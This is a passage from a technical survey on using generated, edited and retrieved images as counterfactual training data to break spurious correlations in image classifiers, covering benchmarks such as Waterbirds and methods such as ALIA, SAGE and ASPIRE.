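# Generated and retrieved images as counterfactual training data against spurious correlations

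## Spurious correlations and how added images can break them

An image classifier learns to label pictures from labelled examples. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, and in most image collections, features other than the object also predict it. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A feature that predicts the label in the training set without determining it, such as the ground under the animal, is a spurious feature, and its link with the label is a spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on this correlation does well on new pictures from the same source but may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

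One remedy changes the training set but not the training method. It adds counterfactual training images, which pair a label with a value of the spurious feature that rarely occurs with it, such as cows on sand or camels on grass. Text-to-image generation makes these images from only a written prompt and random noise. Image editing uses a generative model to change only part of an existing training picture. Retrieval searches a large collection of captioned real pictures for ones that match a query.

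### Why standard training picks up the background

The usual example is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues deliberately built with a spurious correlation in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. Images that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, here the background, form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups.

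| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Share of waterbirds | 85% | 1.6% |

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the same four counts, which add up to the 4,795 images of the original paper.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Every image counts equally, so the large groups have most of the influence, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Samples Speak*. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%.

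That alone does not explain the failure, since a network that recognised the birds would be right every time. The background also has to be easier to learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works out when this happens in an idealised network, with one part for the true signal and another for the spurious one. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the true and the spurious signal, and α the share of training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious part grows faster at the start of training exactly when

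β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

When α is 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the model initially learns the background faster than the bird if the background's signal is more than about 1.1 times as strong. The loss on the majority then falls from the first step while the loss on the minority rises. When α is 0.5, the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold, which is the theoretical argument for balancing the counts.

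The model is very simple, but a proof for a more ordinary network supports the same conclusion. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network learning XOR, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. A training set large enough to learn the task is no longer large enough once a simpler, linear cue correlates with the label.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between a simple rule and a more complex one as a tradeoff between, roughly, the length of the rule and the length of the list of exceptions to it. The list grows with the data, until a more complex rule with fewer exceptions has the shorter combined length. The 56 waterbirds on land make a short list of exceptions, which a large network can memorise. This is consistent with what Sagawa and colleagues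 found when they trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, to convergence. It classified every training image correctly, including all the waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 60.0%.

Newer models still have the problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds less and less related to them and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the most related backgrounds to the least. Roder and Schweighofer tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. Even with a prompt telling it to ignore the background, the model scored 70.6% on its worst group.

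### Evening out the counts

Adding 3,314 landbirds on water and 1,001 waterbirds on land would give each background 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds. Waterbirds would then make up 23% of the images on each background, so the background would no longer predict the label. A classifier that used only the background could do no better than answer "landbird" every time, which would be right for 77% of the images.

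This takes 4,315 new images, nearly as many as the original set contains. The share of birds shown on water must be the same for landbirds and waterbirds, but it can take other values. Adding 1,739 landbirds on water and 1,867 waterbirds on land would bring both shares to 35% with 3,606 new images, though waterbirds would then make up more of the set than before. Deleting images could also balance the set, but cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave only 224 images. Reweighting counts the rare images more heavily but adds none, so the network still has only 56 images of waterbirds on land to learn from.

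Even a few images that break a spurious correlation can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 images of the two rare groups, 5% of the training set, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Heavy use of ordinary augmentation, such as blending images and shifting colours, lowered it further, to 15.9%.

Added images do little to break a spurious correlation if they repeat it. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in training but was random in the test. Training on the original digits gave 35.9% accuracy. Adding images from an ordinary generative network raised that to only 40.7%, presumably because a generator fitted to the biased set reproduces its link between colour and label. Adding digits with deliberately mismatched colours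 instead raised accuracy to 95.1%.

Balancing the counts does not guarantee that a classifier will ignore the spurious feature. *When More is Less* (2023) examined training sets pooled from several hospitals. Balancing helped in 45 of the 47 cases where a second source of data had hurt performance, but it made performance worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second source had helped, probably because it discarded data. Adding images avoids that loss, but not another problem that the paper discusses. The label and the spurious feature can be independent across the whole dataset but dependent given the input, so a model may still use the spurious feature. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) discusses a related cause of failure, unobserved factors that connect the label with the spurious feature by another route. Waterbirds is a favourable case for balancing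 because the experimenters chose each background themselves.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

In causal theory, a counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as what this picture would have looked like with a different background. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) sets out Judea Pearl's three steps for answering such a question. One recovers the unobserved circumstances behind the actual picture, sets the chosen factor to its new value, and works out the resulting picture. Everything that does not depend on the changed factor stays the same. Nobody has the true causal model of a photograph, so in practice a trained generator stands in for it. Reddy and colleagues, for example, turned pictures of dark-haired men into pictures of the same men with blond hair.

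The looser sense of "counterfactual", as in "counterfactual training image", covers any picture with an unusual combination of label and spurious feature. A generated image of a gull in a bamboo forest qualifies, and so does a real photograph of one, though neither is an altered version of a training picture. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) prefer "interventional" in *Not Just Pretty Pictures* and apply it to both edits and pictures generated from scratch.

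Images that are counterfactual in the looser sense are enough to remove a correlation, because the correlation depends on how many images are in each group. In the Waterbirds table, an image of a waterbird on land adds one to its cell whether it was edited from an image of a waterbird on water or generated from a text prompt.

Unpaired pictures give less control over everything other than the background. In a strict pair, the bird, its pose and the light are the same and only the background differs, so the background cannot account for the label. Unpaired pictures may differ from the old ones in many ways at once. If all the added waterbirds on land happened to be in flight, flight would become a new clue. Pairs also allow the network to be penalized during training for responding differently to the two versions. Sauer and Geiger compared the two kinds directly and found that several images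 sharing the same random noise, with the factors varied, trained better classifiers than images that each had their own noise. They hypothesize that the shared noise gives a steadier signal.

Adding generated images carries a further risk because they differ statistically from photographs in ways a network can detect, a difference known as the real–synthetic gap. In the balanced Waterbirds set above, every generated image on land would show a waterbird and every generated image on water would show a landbird. A network could predict the type of bird that matches the background in original images and the opposite type in generated ones. It would be right on 8,870 of 9,110 images, or 97%, without using any features of the birds. Edited images can also carry traces of the generator. Retrieved photographs do not, but they would still stand out among the Waterbirds originals, which are composites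 of birds pasted onto backgrounds.

### Measures and test sets

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

min over groups g of (correct predictions in g) / (images in g).

The Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, which makes the rare groups large enough to measure. Scores for standard training still vary considerably with the details of training. Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% and Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%, both with a ResNet-50. A method's gain is therefore most informative when the baseline comes from the same experiment.

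The bias gap is the drop in accuracy when the spurious feature stops agreeing with the label. A small gap does not by itself mean a classifier is good, because it could be equally inaccurate in both conditions.

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. The standard classifier of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group. Yuan and colleagues instead measure two bias gaps on a subset of CelebA, one with the link between hair colour and gender randomised in the test set and one with the link reversed.

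ImageNet-9 sorts pictures into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from the same class (Mixed-Same) or from a random class (Mixed-Rand). The bias gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Both contain pasted objects, so the effects of pasting largely cancel out. Models that Xiao and colleagues trained on the ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures had gaps of 13 to 22 points. The gap should be reported with accuracy on the original pictures, because a model can have a small gap and still classify those pictures poorly. In Sauer and Geiger's comparison, a network trained only on random backgrounds had a gap of 0.2 points but scored 73.3% on the original pictures, against 95.6% for a network with ordinary ImageNet training.

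Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among a model's answers that match either the shape or the texture, the share that match the texture is called its texture bias. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture bias of about 79%, according to Sauer and Geiger's figures.

MetaShift consists of unaltered photographs, grouped by the object they show and its surroundings. A common task is to tell cats from dogs when most of the training cats are indoors and most of the training dogs are outdoors. The animals are harder to separate cleanly from their surroundings than the birds in Waterbirds, which were pasted onto their backgrounds.

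### Diffusion models and CLIP

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise ε into a real picture x₀ to get x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so x_t is almost pure noise by the last steps. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step and a caption, and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, often dozens of times. The prompt influences every step through the network's attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to words. Stable Diffusion, the model that Yuan and colleagues used, was trained on captioned web pictures from the LAION collection and takes up about 8 gigabytes. It can combine concepts in new ways, for example by placing a waterbird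 in a bamboo forest. The same process can edit a picture if it starts from a partly noised version of it instead of pure noise.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to turn a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and another to do the same for a text, so that the two can be compared. OpenAI trained the networks together on 400 million captioned pictures, raising the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowering it for mismatched pairs. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), for a picture and a text or for two pictures. Retrieval systems use it to rank pictures against a query, and Yuan and colleagues used it to discard generated pictures that scored low against a text naming the object or a text naming the surroundings. CLIP can also classify pictures by choosing the label whose text is most similar, but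 its predictions depend on backgrounds, and Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5% on Waterbirds. A high score for "waterbird" may therefore partly reflect the water in the picture, and a filter that relies on it could discard the pictures of waterbirds on land that the training set lacks.

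## Deciding which association to break and writing the prompts

Generating, editing or retrieving counterfactual images requires deciding what to vary, and the training labels alone cannot determine that. If every waterbird in a collection is on water, "waterbirds have webbed feet" and "waterbirds have water behind them" fit the labels equally well. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows more generally that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. Choosing between them requires either a person's knowledge of the subject or an assumption built into the method. The methods below require progressively less human input in advance, and the last requires a person's judgement afterwards.

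### Prompts written by a person

Someone who already knows the spurious feature can write prompts by pairing each class with each context. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird in a forest". The same prompts can also be used as search queries to retrieve images.

Prompts that name the class but not the context do little to break the association between them. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) doubled the size of three training sets by adding images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of [class name]". Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5% on Waterbirds, barely changed on CelebA (44.6% to 44.1%) and rose slightly on MetaShift (64.2% to 65.6%). The generated images presumably show most waterbirds on water, as real photographs do.

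Naming the right context can help a lot if the new images match it exactly. Alavi started from a hand-written list of candidate edits and pasted the birds in Waterbirds onto different backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.1% to 94.0%.

### Context descriptions from captions

ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation) draws its list of contexts from the training images. In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) supply only the broad category, such as "bird", and the opening words of a prompt. A captioning model describes every training image, and GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into descriptions of scenes, actions and camera positions. A second prompt tells GPT-4 to remove any mention of the type of bird and return fewer than ten descriptions that cover as wide a range as possible. Captions that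 name the wrong species do no harm, since this step removes the species.

For Waterbirds, ALIA produced seven descriptions, including "in a bamboo forest with a green background", "swimming in a lake with mountains in the background" and "perched on a car window". ALIA adds the class name to each description and edits the training images to match. It uses every description for both classes, so one that came from pictures of landbirds can apply to waterbirds, but also to landbirds again. Three of the seven describe land, three describe water (counting a beach as water) and the car window is neither. So of the 14 combinations of bird class and description, 6 break the correlation and 6 repeat it.

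Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA on a version of Waterbirds with 1,139 training images and none in the two rare groups. On the standard Waterbirds test set, a ResNet-50 reached 63.6% accuracy with edits from one hand-written prompt, 70.2% with ALIA's descriptions and 71.4% once filters had removed failed edits. The hand-written prompt only placed the bird "in nature", so this is evidence that specific contexts help, but not that a language model chooses them better than an informed person would. Dunlap and colleagues describe the result as much lower than the state of the art on Waterbirds, and suggest extending ALIA to identify underrepresented pairs of class and context.

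A trained classifier's mistakes can point to those pairs. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, caption the validation images that a classifier gets wrong, one class at a time, and extract the common keywords. They then score each keyword a:

score(a) = sim(a, wrong images) − sim(a, correct images),

where sim is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and the images. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.17 because it fits both sets about equally well. For landbirds the procedure found "ocean". It also found an association in ImageNet that nobody had planted: the classifier tended to label ants on flowers as bees. Each keyword comes with the class that needs it, which ALIA's descriptions lack. The price is a validation set that contains some of the rare pairs, and the one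 in Dunlap and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment had none.

### Searching for prompts on which the classifier fails

A prompt enters a diffusion model as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) adjusts these vectors directly, so the final prompt need not correspond to real words. The method generates images of a known class, passes them to the classifier, and changes the vectors to raise the classifier's loss.

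This search alone can find pictures that are difficult but irrelevant, such as animals in snow when the classifier will be used on grassland. Guided adversarial prompts therefore also have to stay close to the conditions of interest. The search minimises the average of

−L(f(x), y) + λ_t · ‖E_t(c) − e_t‖ − λ_i · cos(E_i(x), e_i),

where c is the prompt, x an image generated from it with label y, f the classifier and L its loss. E_t and E_i are CLIP's text and image encoders. A person supplies written descriptions of the target conditions, unlabelled example pictures, or both, and e_t and e_i are their average embeddings. The weights λ_t and λ_i set how strongly each kind of guidance counts, and either can be zero.

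On Waterbirds without the rare groups, Yeo and colleagues guided the prompt search with ALIA's seven descriptions. The search tended to produce waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, although nobody had specified those pairs. The classifier already handled the other pairs well, so images of them would have produced little loss. When few images were added, the prompts it found led to higher accuracy than any of the alternatives.

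The clearest figures come from iWildCam, a set of photographs taken by automatic wildlife cameras. The task was to recognise six kinds of animal, or an empty scene, at two camera locations absent from training. Guidance came from 64 unlabelled pictures for each location by day and by night. With 2,224 generated images, a ResNet-50 reached 84.0%, against 72.9% with a plain prompt. Dunlap and colleagues report a slightly higher score for ALIA, 84.9%, with the same number of images but a different editing method. When Yeo and colleagues added fewer images, however, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points with adversarial prompts and by 9 with ALIA's.

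The prompts may also work well only for the classifier that guided the search. With prompts found using the ResNet, a vision transformer, another type of network, reached 72.6%, slightly less than the 73.1% it reached with the plain prompt. With prompts found using the transformer, it reached 77.2%, and those prompts worked almost as well for the ResNet as the ones found using the ResNet.

Searching for generated images with high loss can produce images that no longer fit their label. Some camera-trap images showed an elephant next to the giraffe, which made "giraffe" a poor label and gave the classifier no useful information about backgrounds. For iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues therefore rewarded uncertainty in the classifier's prediction instead of error.

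### Starting from the misleading region

Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis (SCGS) keeps the context from an existing picture, so the prompt doesn't need to describe it. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate beds with cats and labels a dog on a bed as a cat. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses Grad-CAM++, which estimates from the network's gradients how much each region contributed to a prediction. If Grad-CAM++ highlights the bed, SCGS keeps that region and uses Stable Diffusion to redraw the rest with the true label, "dog", as the prompt, producing a new picture of a dog with the same bed. To cover different kinds of mistake while limiting computation, SCGS sorts the misclassified training images of each class into clusters and samples 20% of them.

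Worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 on MetaShift rose from 62.2% to 75.3%. Regenerating the sampled images without keeping any particular region gave 68.8%, so about half of the gain came from locating the region to keep.

SCGS works only if the classifier misclassifies some training images, and the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds misclassified none. SCGS also assumes that the highlighted region is context rather than part of the object. If the region includes a dog's head, for example, the new picture keeps the feature that the classifier should learn to use correctly, and may surround it with a second dog.

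### Clusters in place of names

SAGE (Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement) uses neither group labels nor a description of the context. It assumes that pictures with the same spurious feature look alike to a pretrained network, and that the small clusters are the ones that need more images. Luo and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. CLIP turns each training image into a vector. Affinity Propagation, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, then groups the images within each class.
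2. Each cluster gets a new token, a made-up word whose vector starts out as that of "photo". The program fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on the training images with the prompt "a photo of", the class name and the token. Fine-tuning changes only the token vectors and a small set of added weights, so each token comes to stand for the look of its cluster.
3. Tokens of the same class that end up with very similar vectors form one merged group. Otherwise a common kind of picture that the algorithm had split into many small clusters would look rare.
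4. The program generates as many images as the training set contains. It chooses each merged group with probability proportional to 1/N, where N is the group's number of training images. A group of 25 therefore gets four times as many new images as a group of 100.
5. A ResNet-50 learns from the original and generated images together by standard training.
6. The program generates a second, smaller set with the same number of images for every merged group. It freezes the network and retrains only the last layer on this set, a procedure called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

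The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MaskTune and DISC are the strongest of the earlier methods that Luo and colleagues classify as not using group labels. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained classifier relies on most, then continues training it. DISC looks for visual concepts whose link with the label is unstable and mixes them into the training images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
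|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| MaskTune | 86.4 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| DISC | 88.7 | – | 73.5 |
| SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| SAGE without step 6 | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| SAGE without steps 4 and 5 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

The last row shows a classifier trained only on the original images, with its last layer retrained on the generated balanced set (the best of three set sizes). This retraining alone accounts for most of the improvement on all three data sets. Adding the generated training images brings a further 0.9, 3.1 and 5.7 points. SAGE's headline figures are therefore better evidence for using generated images to correct the last layer than for using them to enlarge a training set.

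Luo and colleagues later used the true group labels to check how well the clusters matched the spurious feature. On average, 93.7% of a cluster's images shared the same background on Waterbirds, 98.2% the same gender on CelebA, and 72.5% the same surroundings on MetaShift. Putting each class into a single cluster would score 86%, 58% and 63% by the same measure, so the match is impressive only on CelebA. A cluster can also be small because of an unusual pose or lighting, and adding more images like those would leave the correlation in place.

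The MetaShift training set in this experiment has no rare pairs of animal and object to add images to. All its cats appear with beds or sofas and all its dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. SAGE's gain on MetaShift must therefore come from greater variety within each class.

More outside information can still help. In Luo and colleagues' comparison of generative methods, *DDB* (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) had the best result on Waterbirds, 93.0%. It changes the bird and keeps the background, but it needs a separate segmentation model and prior group information. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract foreground and background features from captions, then uses image edits to find which features are spurious. It reached 78.7% without a balanced validation set.

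### Asking a person afterwards

A person who cannot list the spurious features in advance may still recognise one. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that builds on this, called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. For each training image, a diffusion-based program makes a small change that flips the classifier's decision. A teacher compares the two versions and judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set under its original label, and the classifier trains again.

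For example, the program may try to change a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier labels it "not blond", and produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the picture goes into the training set as "blond". Blond men are the rarest group in CelebA. The teacher needs to recognize blond hair but does not need to suspect beforehand that gender matters.

In one test, a classifier had to tell smiling from serious faces in 1,000 CelebA portraits. Bender and colleagues had added a copyright tag that correlated strongly with smiling. The method raised accuracy averaged over the four groups from 51.3% to 79.6%, compared with 68.7% for the best competing method. It also worked on this data when the correlation was perfect, which left the rare groups empty.

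The teacher in that test, however, was a second network trained on data without the correlation, which a real user would not have. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on an artificial task about the brightness of a square, and the person's answers improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the benefit comes from the judgements, not the extra pictures.

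### When the named feature is incomplete

Real collections often contain several spurious features, and a prompt that varies one may leave the others alone. Alavi added a second one to Waterbirds, a copyright watermark that agreed with the label in 90% of the training images. In the simplified linear model that Alavi analyses, each feature contributes a fixed amount to a margin:

margin = s_bird ± s_background ± s_watermark.

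A feature's term is added to the margin if the feature agrees with the label and subtracted if it does not, and the prediction is right when the margin is positive. Once training has broken a feature's link with the label, that feature's term disappears. In the standard classifier, the background had a measured strength of 4.4 and the watermark 2.6. A picture with a helpful background and a misleading watermark therefore starts with a margin of s_bird + 4.4 − 2.6. After training has broken the background's link with the label, the margin falls to s_bird − 2.6, because the background no longer makes up for the watermark. If both features are misleading, the same training raises the margin from s_bird − 7.0 to s_bird − 2.6.

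A ResNet-50 behaved the same way. Breaking only the link with the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Breaking only the link with the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But worst-group accuracy, with the groups defined by both features, rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when training broke only the background link, to 85.8% when it broke only the watermark link, and to 98.2% when it broke both. An incomplete list of links to break was therefore much better for the worst group than no list, though it lowered accuracy for others.

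That result depends on counting every combination of features as a group. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) trained classifiers to detect lipstick in CelebA portraits and defined groups by lipstick and earrings only. Withholding information about hair colour made the classifier depend more on earrings, and accuracy on the worst group, people with earrings but no lipstick, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. So someone who tracks only the groups they thought of may see accuracy on the worst one fall.

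### When the named feature belongs to the class

A feature that looks like context may help define the class, or may be hard to change without changing the class. ALIA's description "swimming in a lake" is a borderline case. An editing model prompted to show a woodpecker swimming might give it a duck's body, and the image would enter the training set labeled "landbird".

Alavi simulated such errors by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label. When training had broken only the link with the background, an error rate of 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Wrong labels make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the classifier relies more on the watermark. When training had broken the links with both the background and the watermark, the classifier tolerated more errors.

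Telling context from class can take expert knowledge. Bender and colleagues studied a classifier that had to sort images of rat ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing". Growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone correctly classifies 82% of the 1,507 images, but the layers of cells around the egg define the class. A layperson could easily mistake size for the defining feature and the cell layers for incidental texture, and would then write prompts that give the new images the wrong labels.

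A feature that isn't part of a class's definition can still carry useful information when the object is hard to recognise. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in very small pictures with four artificial marks that each agreed with the label 95% of the time. It scored 99.2% on new pictures of the same kind and 0% on its worst group. Breaking all four links raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but the classifier could reach only about 73% from the animals alone, so it lost much of its accuracy on pictures of the original kind. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the marks will still agree with the label where the classifier is used.

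Identifying the right association is also not enough if the generated images don't make the intended change. In another of Alavi's experiments, a captioning model and a language model compared a classifier's mistakes with its most confident correct answers and proposed what to vary. On Waterbirds, they correctly identified the background. Training with exact background swaps gave 93.5% worst-group accuracy, while training with a generative model's edits gave only 80.0% and standard training gave 74.1%. Across the data sets where Alavi could verify the generated edits, only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

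## Generating new images from text

Alavi's checks showed that editing a training picture often leaves its old background in place. Text-to-image generation starts from random noise, so there is no old background to replace. This also means that everything in the new picture, including the bird, has to come from what the generator learned from its own training data.

### From a prompt to a picture

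Given the prompt "a waterbird standing in a forest", Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors, and it draws random noise. To save computation, it works with a compressed version of the picture called a latent. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, which is 1/48 as many numbers as the pixels need.

As the program removes the noise step by step, the network's attention layers let each region of the latent draw on the words most relevant to it, so the middle might draw mostly on "waterbird" and the edges on "forest". The early steps largely settle the layout, and the later ones add details such as feathers and leaves. A decoder network then expands the latent into pixels. Starting from different noise with the same prompt gives a different bird in a different forest.

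This process alone often follows the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which has become the standard for conditional image generation, according to *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026). At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program combines the two predictions:

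ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + w · [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)].

Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t and w is the guidance scale. When w is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes.

Guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. In an idealised account, a guided generator draws each picture x with a probability proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^w, where p(c | x) is the probability that x would have the caption c. If one picture is twice as likely as another to have the caption, this multiplies its relative probability of being drawn by 2 when w = 1, but by about 180 when w = 7.5, a common value. The generator then returns mostly very typical examples. This could also strengthen a spurious correlation. If most pictures captioned "waterbird" show water, water makes the caption more probable,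 and strong guidance favours pictures with water unless the prompt names another background.

People who generate training data therefore often use weaker guidance. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) set w to 2 when they compared thirteen open-source generators released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers only on generated pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on photographs. With only the class name as the prompt, newer generators followed prompts better but produced worse training data, because their pictures covered a narrower, more polished range. Detailed captions raised accuracy but made the pictures cluster even more tightly. The loss may be smaller when generated pictures only supplement real ones.

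### What starting from noise gains and loses

An image generated from noise retains nothing from a biased source image. When a waterbird photo is edited to replace the water with forest, the bird may still have a reflection beneath it or legs that end at the old waterline. A generator creates the bird and the forest together, so it can include the bird's feet and place them on the ground.

The same freedom also lets the generator get the appearance of the class wrong. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) reports that a pretrained classifier recognised only about half of Stable Diffusion's pictures of rare classes, even though many of those classes had thousands of pictures in the generator's training data. Some of the errors were presumably the classifier's, but a generated picture of the wrong species enters the training set with a wrong label, and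 Alavi's simulation showed how much harm even a few mislabelled pictures can do.

Generated pictures also look different from those in the data set. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generators reproduce fine texture less well than overall shape. The gap between classifiers trained on generated and on real pictures narrowed when both were given only depth maps, which contain no texture. Generators also tend to put the named object large and central in a simple scene, while everyday photographs often show it small and among other things.

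### Inherited associations

A generator learns from its own training data which things appear together. If mallards in that data are nearly always on water, an image of a mallard in a forest is improbable, and a generator prompted for one may add a pond or produce a different bird.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, measured how much of what distinguishes an image collection carries over to pictures generated by a model trained on it. They trained a network to tell which of three large web collections a photograph came from, and it was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, without captions, and repeated the test on the generated pictures. Accuracy was 77.6%, so the generated pictures kept most of what distinguished the collections.

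Prompts can also transmit bias. In a second test, Zeng and colleagues captioned photographs from the three collections and gave all the captions to the same generator. A network could still identify the source collection of 58.1% of the generated images. Prompts based on captions of a biased training set may therefore reproduce some of its bias, whichever generator is used. However, both results concern whole collections rather than specific correlations, such as the one between waterbirds and water.

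Generators have trouble with some unusual combinations. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a prompt for a mouse chasing a cat tends to produce a cat chasing a mouse. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes failures on prompts such as "a toad cheerleading" to the rarity of such concepts in the training data. *DOS* (2025) examined captions from a web collection of the kind used to train generators. For pairs of objects, it divided the number of captions that mention both by the number that mention at least one. This ratio was significantly lower for objects that usually appear against different backgrounds. Generators also have trouble combining such objects, and counterfactual training images need these combinations.

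Prompting a model to leave something out is especially unreliable. *ASPIRE* reports that Stable Diffusion usually includes dogs when given the prompt "picture of a dog sled", and often still does so when the prompt ends with "without a dog".

Occasional failures of this kind matter less than wrong labels. Suppose that a fifth of the 1,001 new images of waterbirds on land needed to balance Waterbirds showed water instead, and that all the new landbird images were as intended. Most of the correlation would still be gone, since waterbirds would make up 20% of the images on land and 26% of those on water, compared with 1.6% and 85% in the original set. If nearly every image fails, as with the dog sleds, the new images only strengthen the correlation.

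### Personalisation

Personalisation teaches a generator what the objects or scenes in a particular data set look like. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced a simple form of it, Textual Inversion, which adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and leaves the generator itself unchanged. The program puts the word in a prompt, adds noise to a few example pictures and adjusts only the word's vector v to reduce the error in the predicted noise:

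minimise over v: E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖².

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction of it, and c(v) is the encoded prompt containing the new word. Once learned, the word can be used in other prompts, such as "a photo of [new word] in a forest". Other methods also adjust the generator's weights, as Luo and colleagues did for SAGE.

The new word takes on whatever the example pictures have in common. If they all show waterbirds on water, it may come to mean a bird on water, and personalisation then strengthens the correlation. More varied examples can weaken an association. *An Image is Worth One Word* shows that relearning "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures increased the variety of gender and ethnicity in the generated images. *Beyond Objects* (2025) tackles the problem for classes that look alike, such as related species. Its fine-tuning and generation method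 is meant to preserve the features of the class while weakening its link with the context.

### ASPIRE: learning a class from edited pictures

ASPIRE (2024) personalises the generator on pictures from which it has already removed the spurious feature. It has six steps:

1. Train a classifier by standard training and take a random sample of the training images that it classifies correctly. Most of these should contain the spurious feature.
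2. Caption each sampled image.
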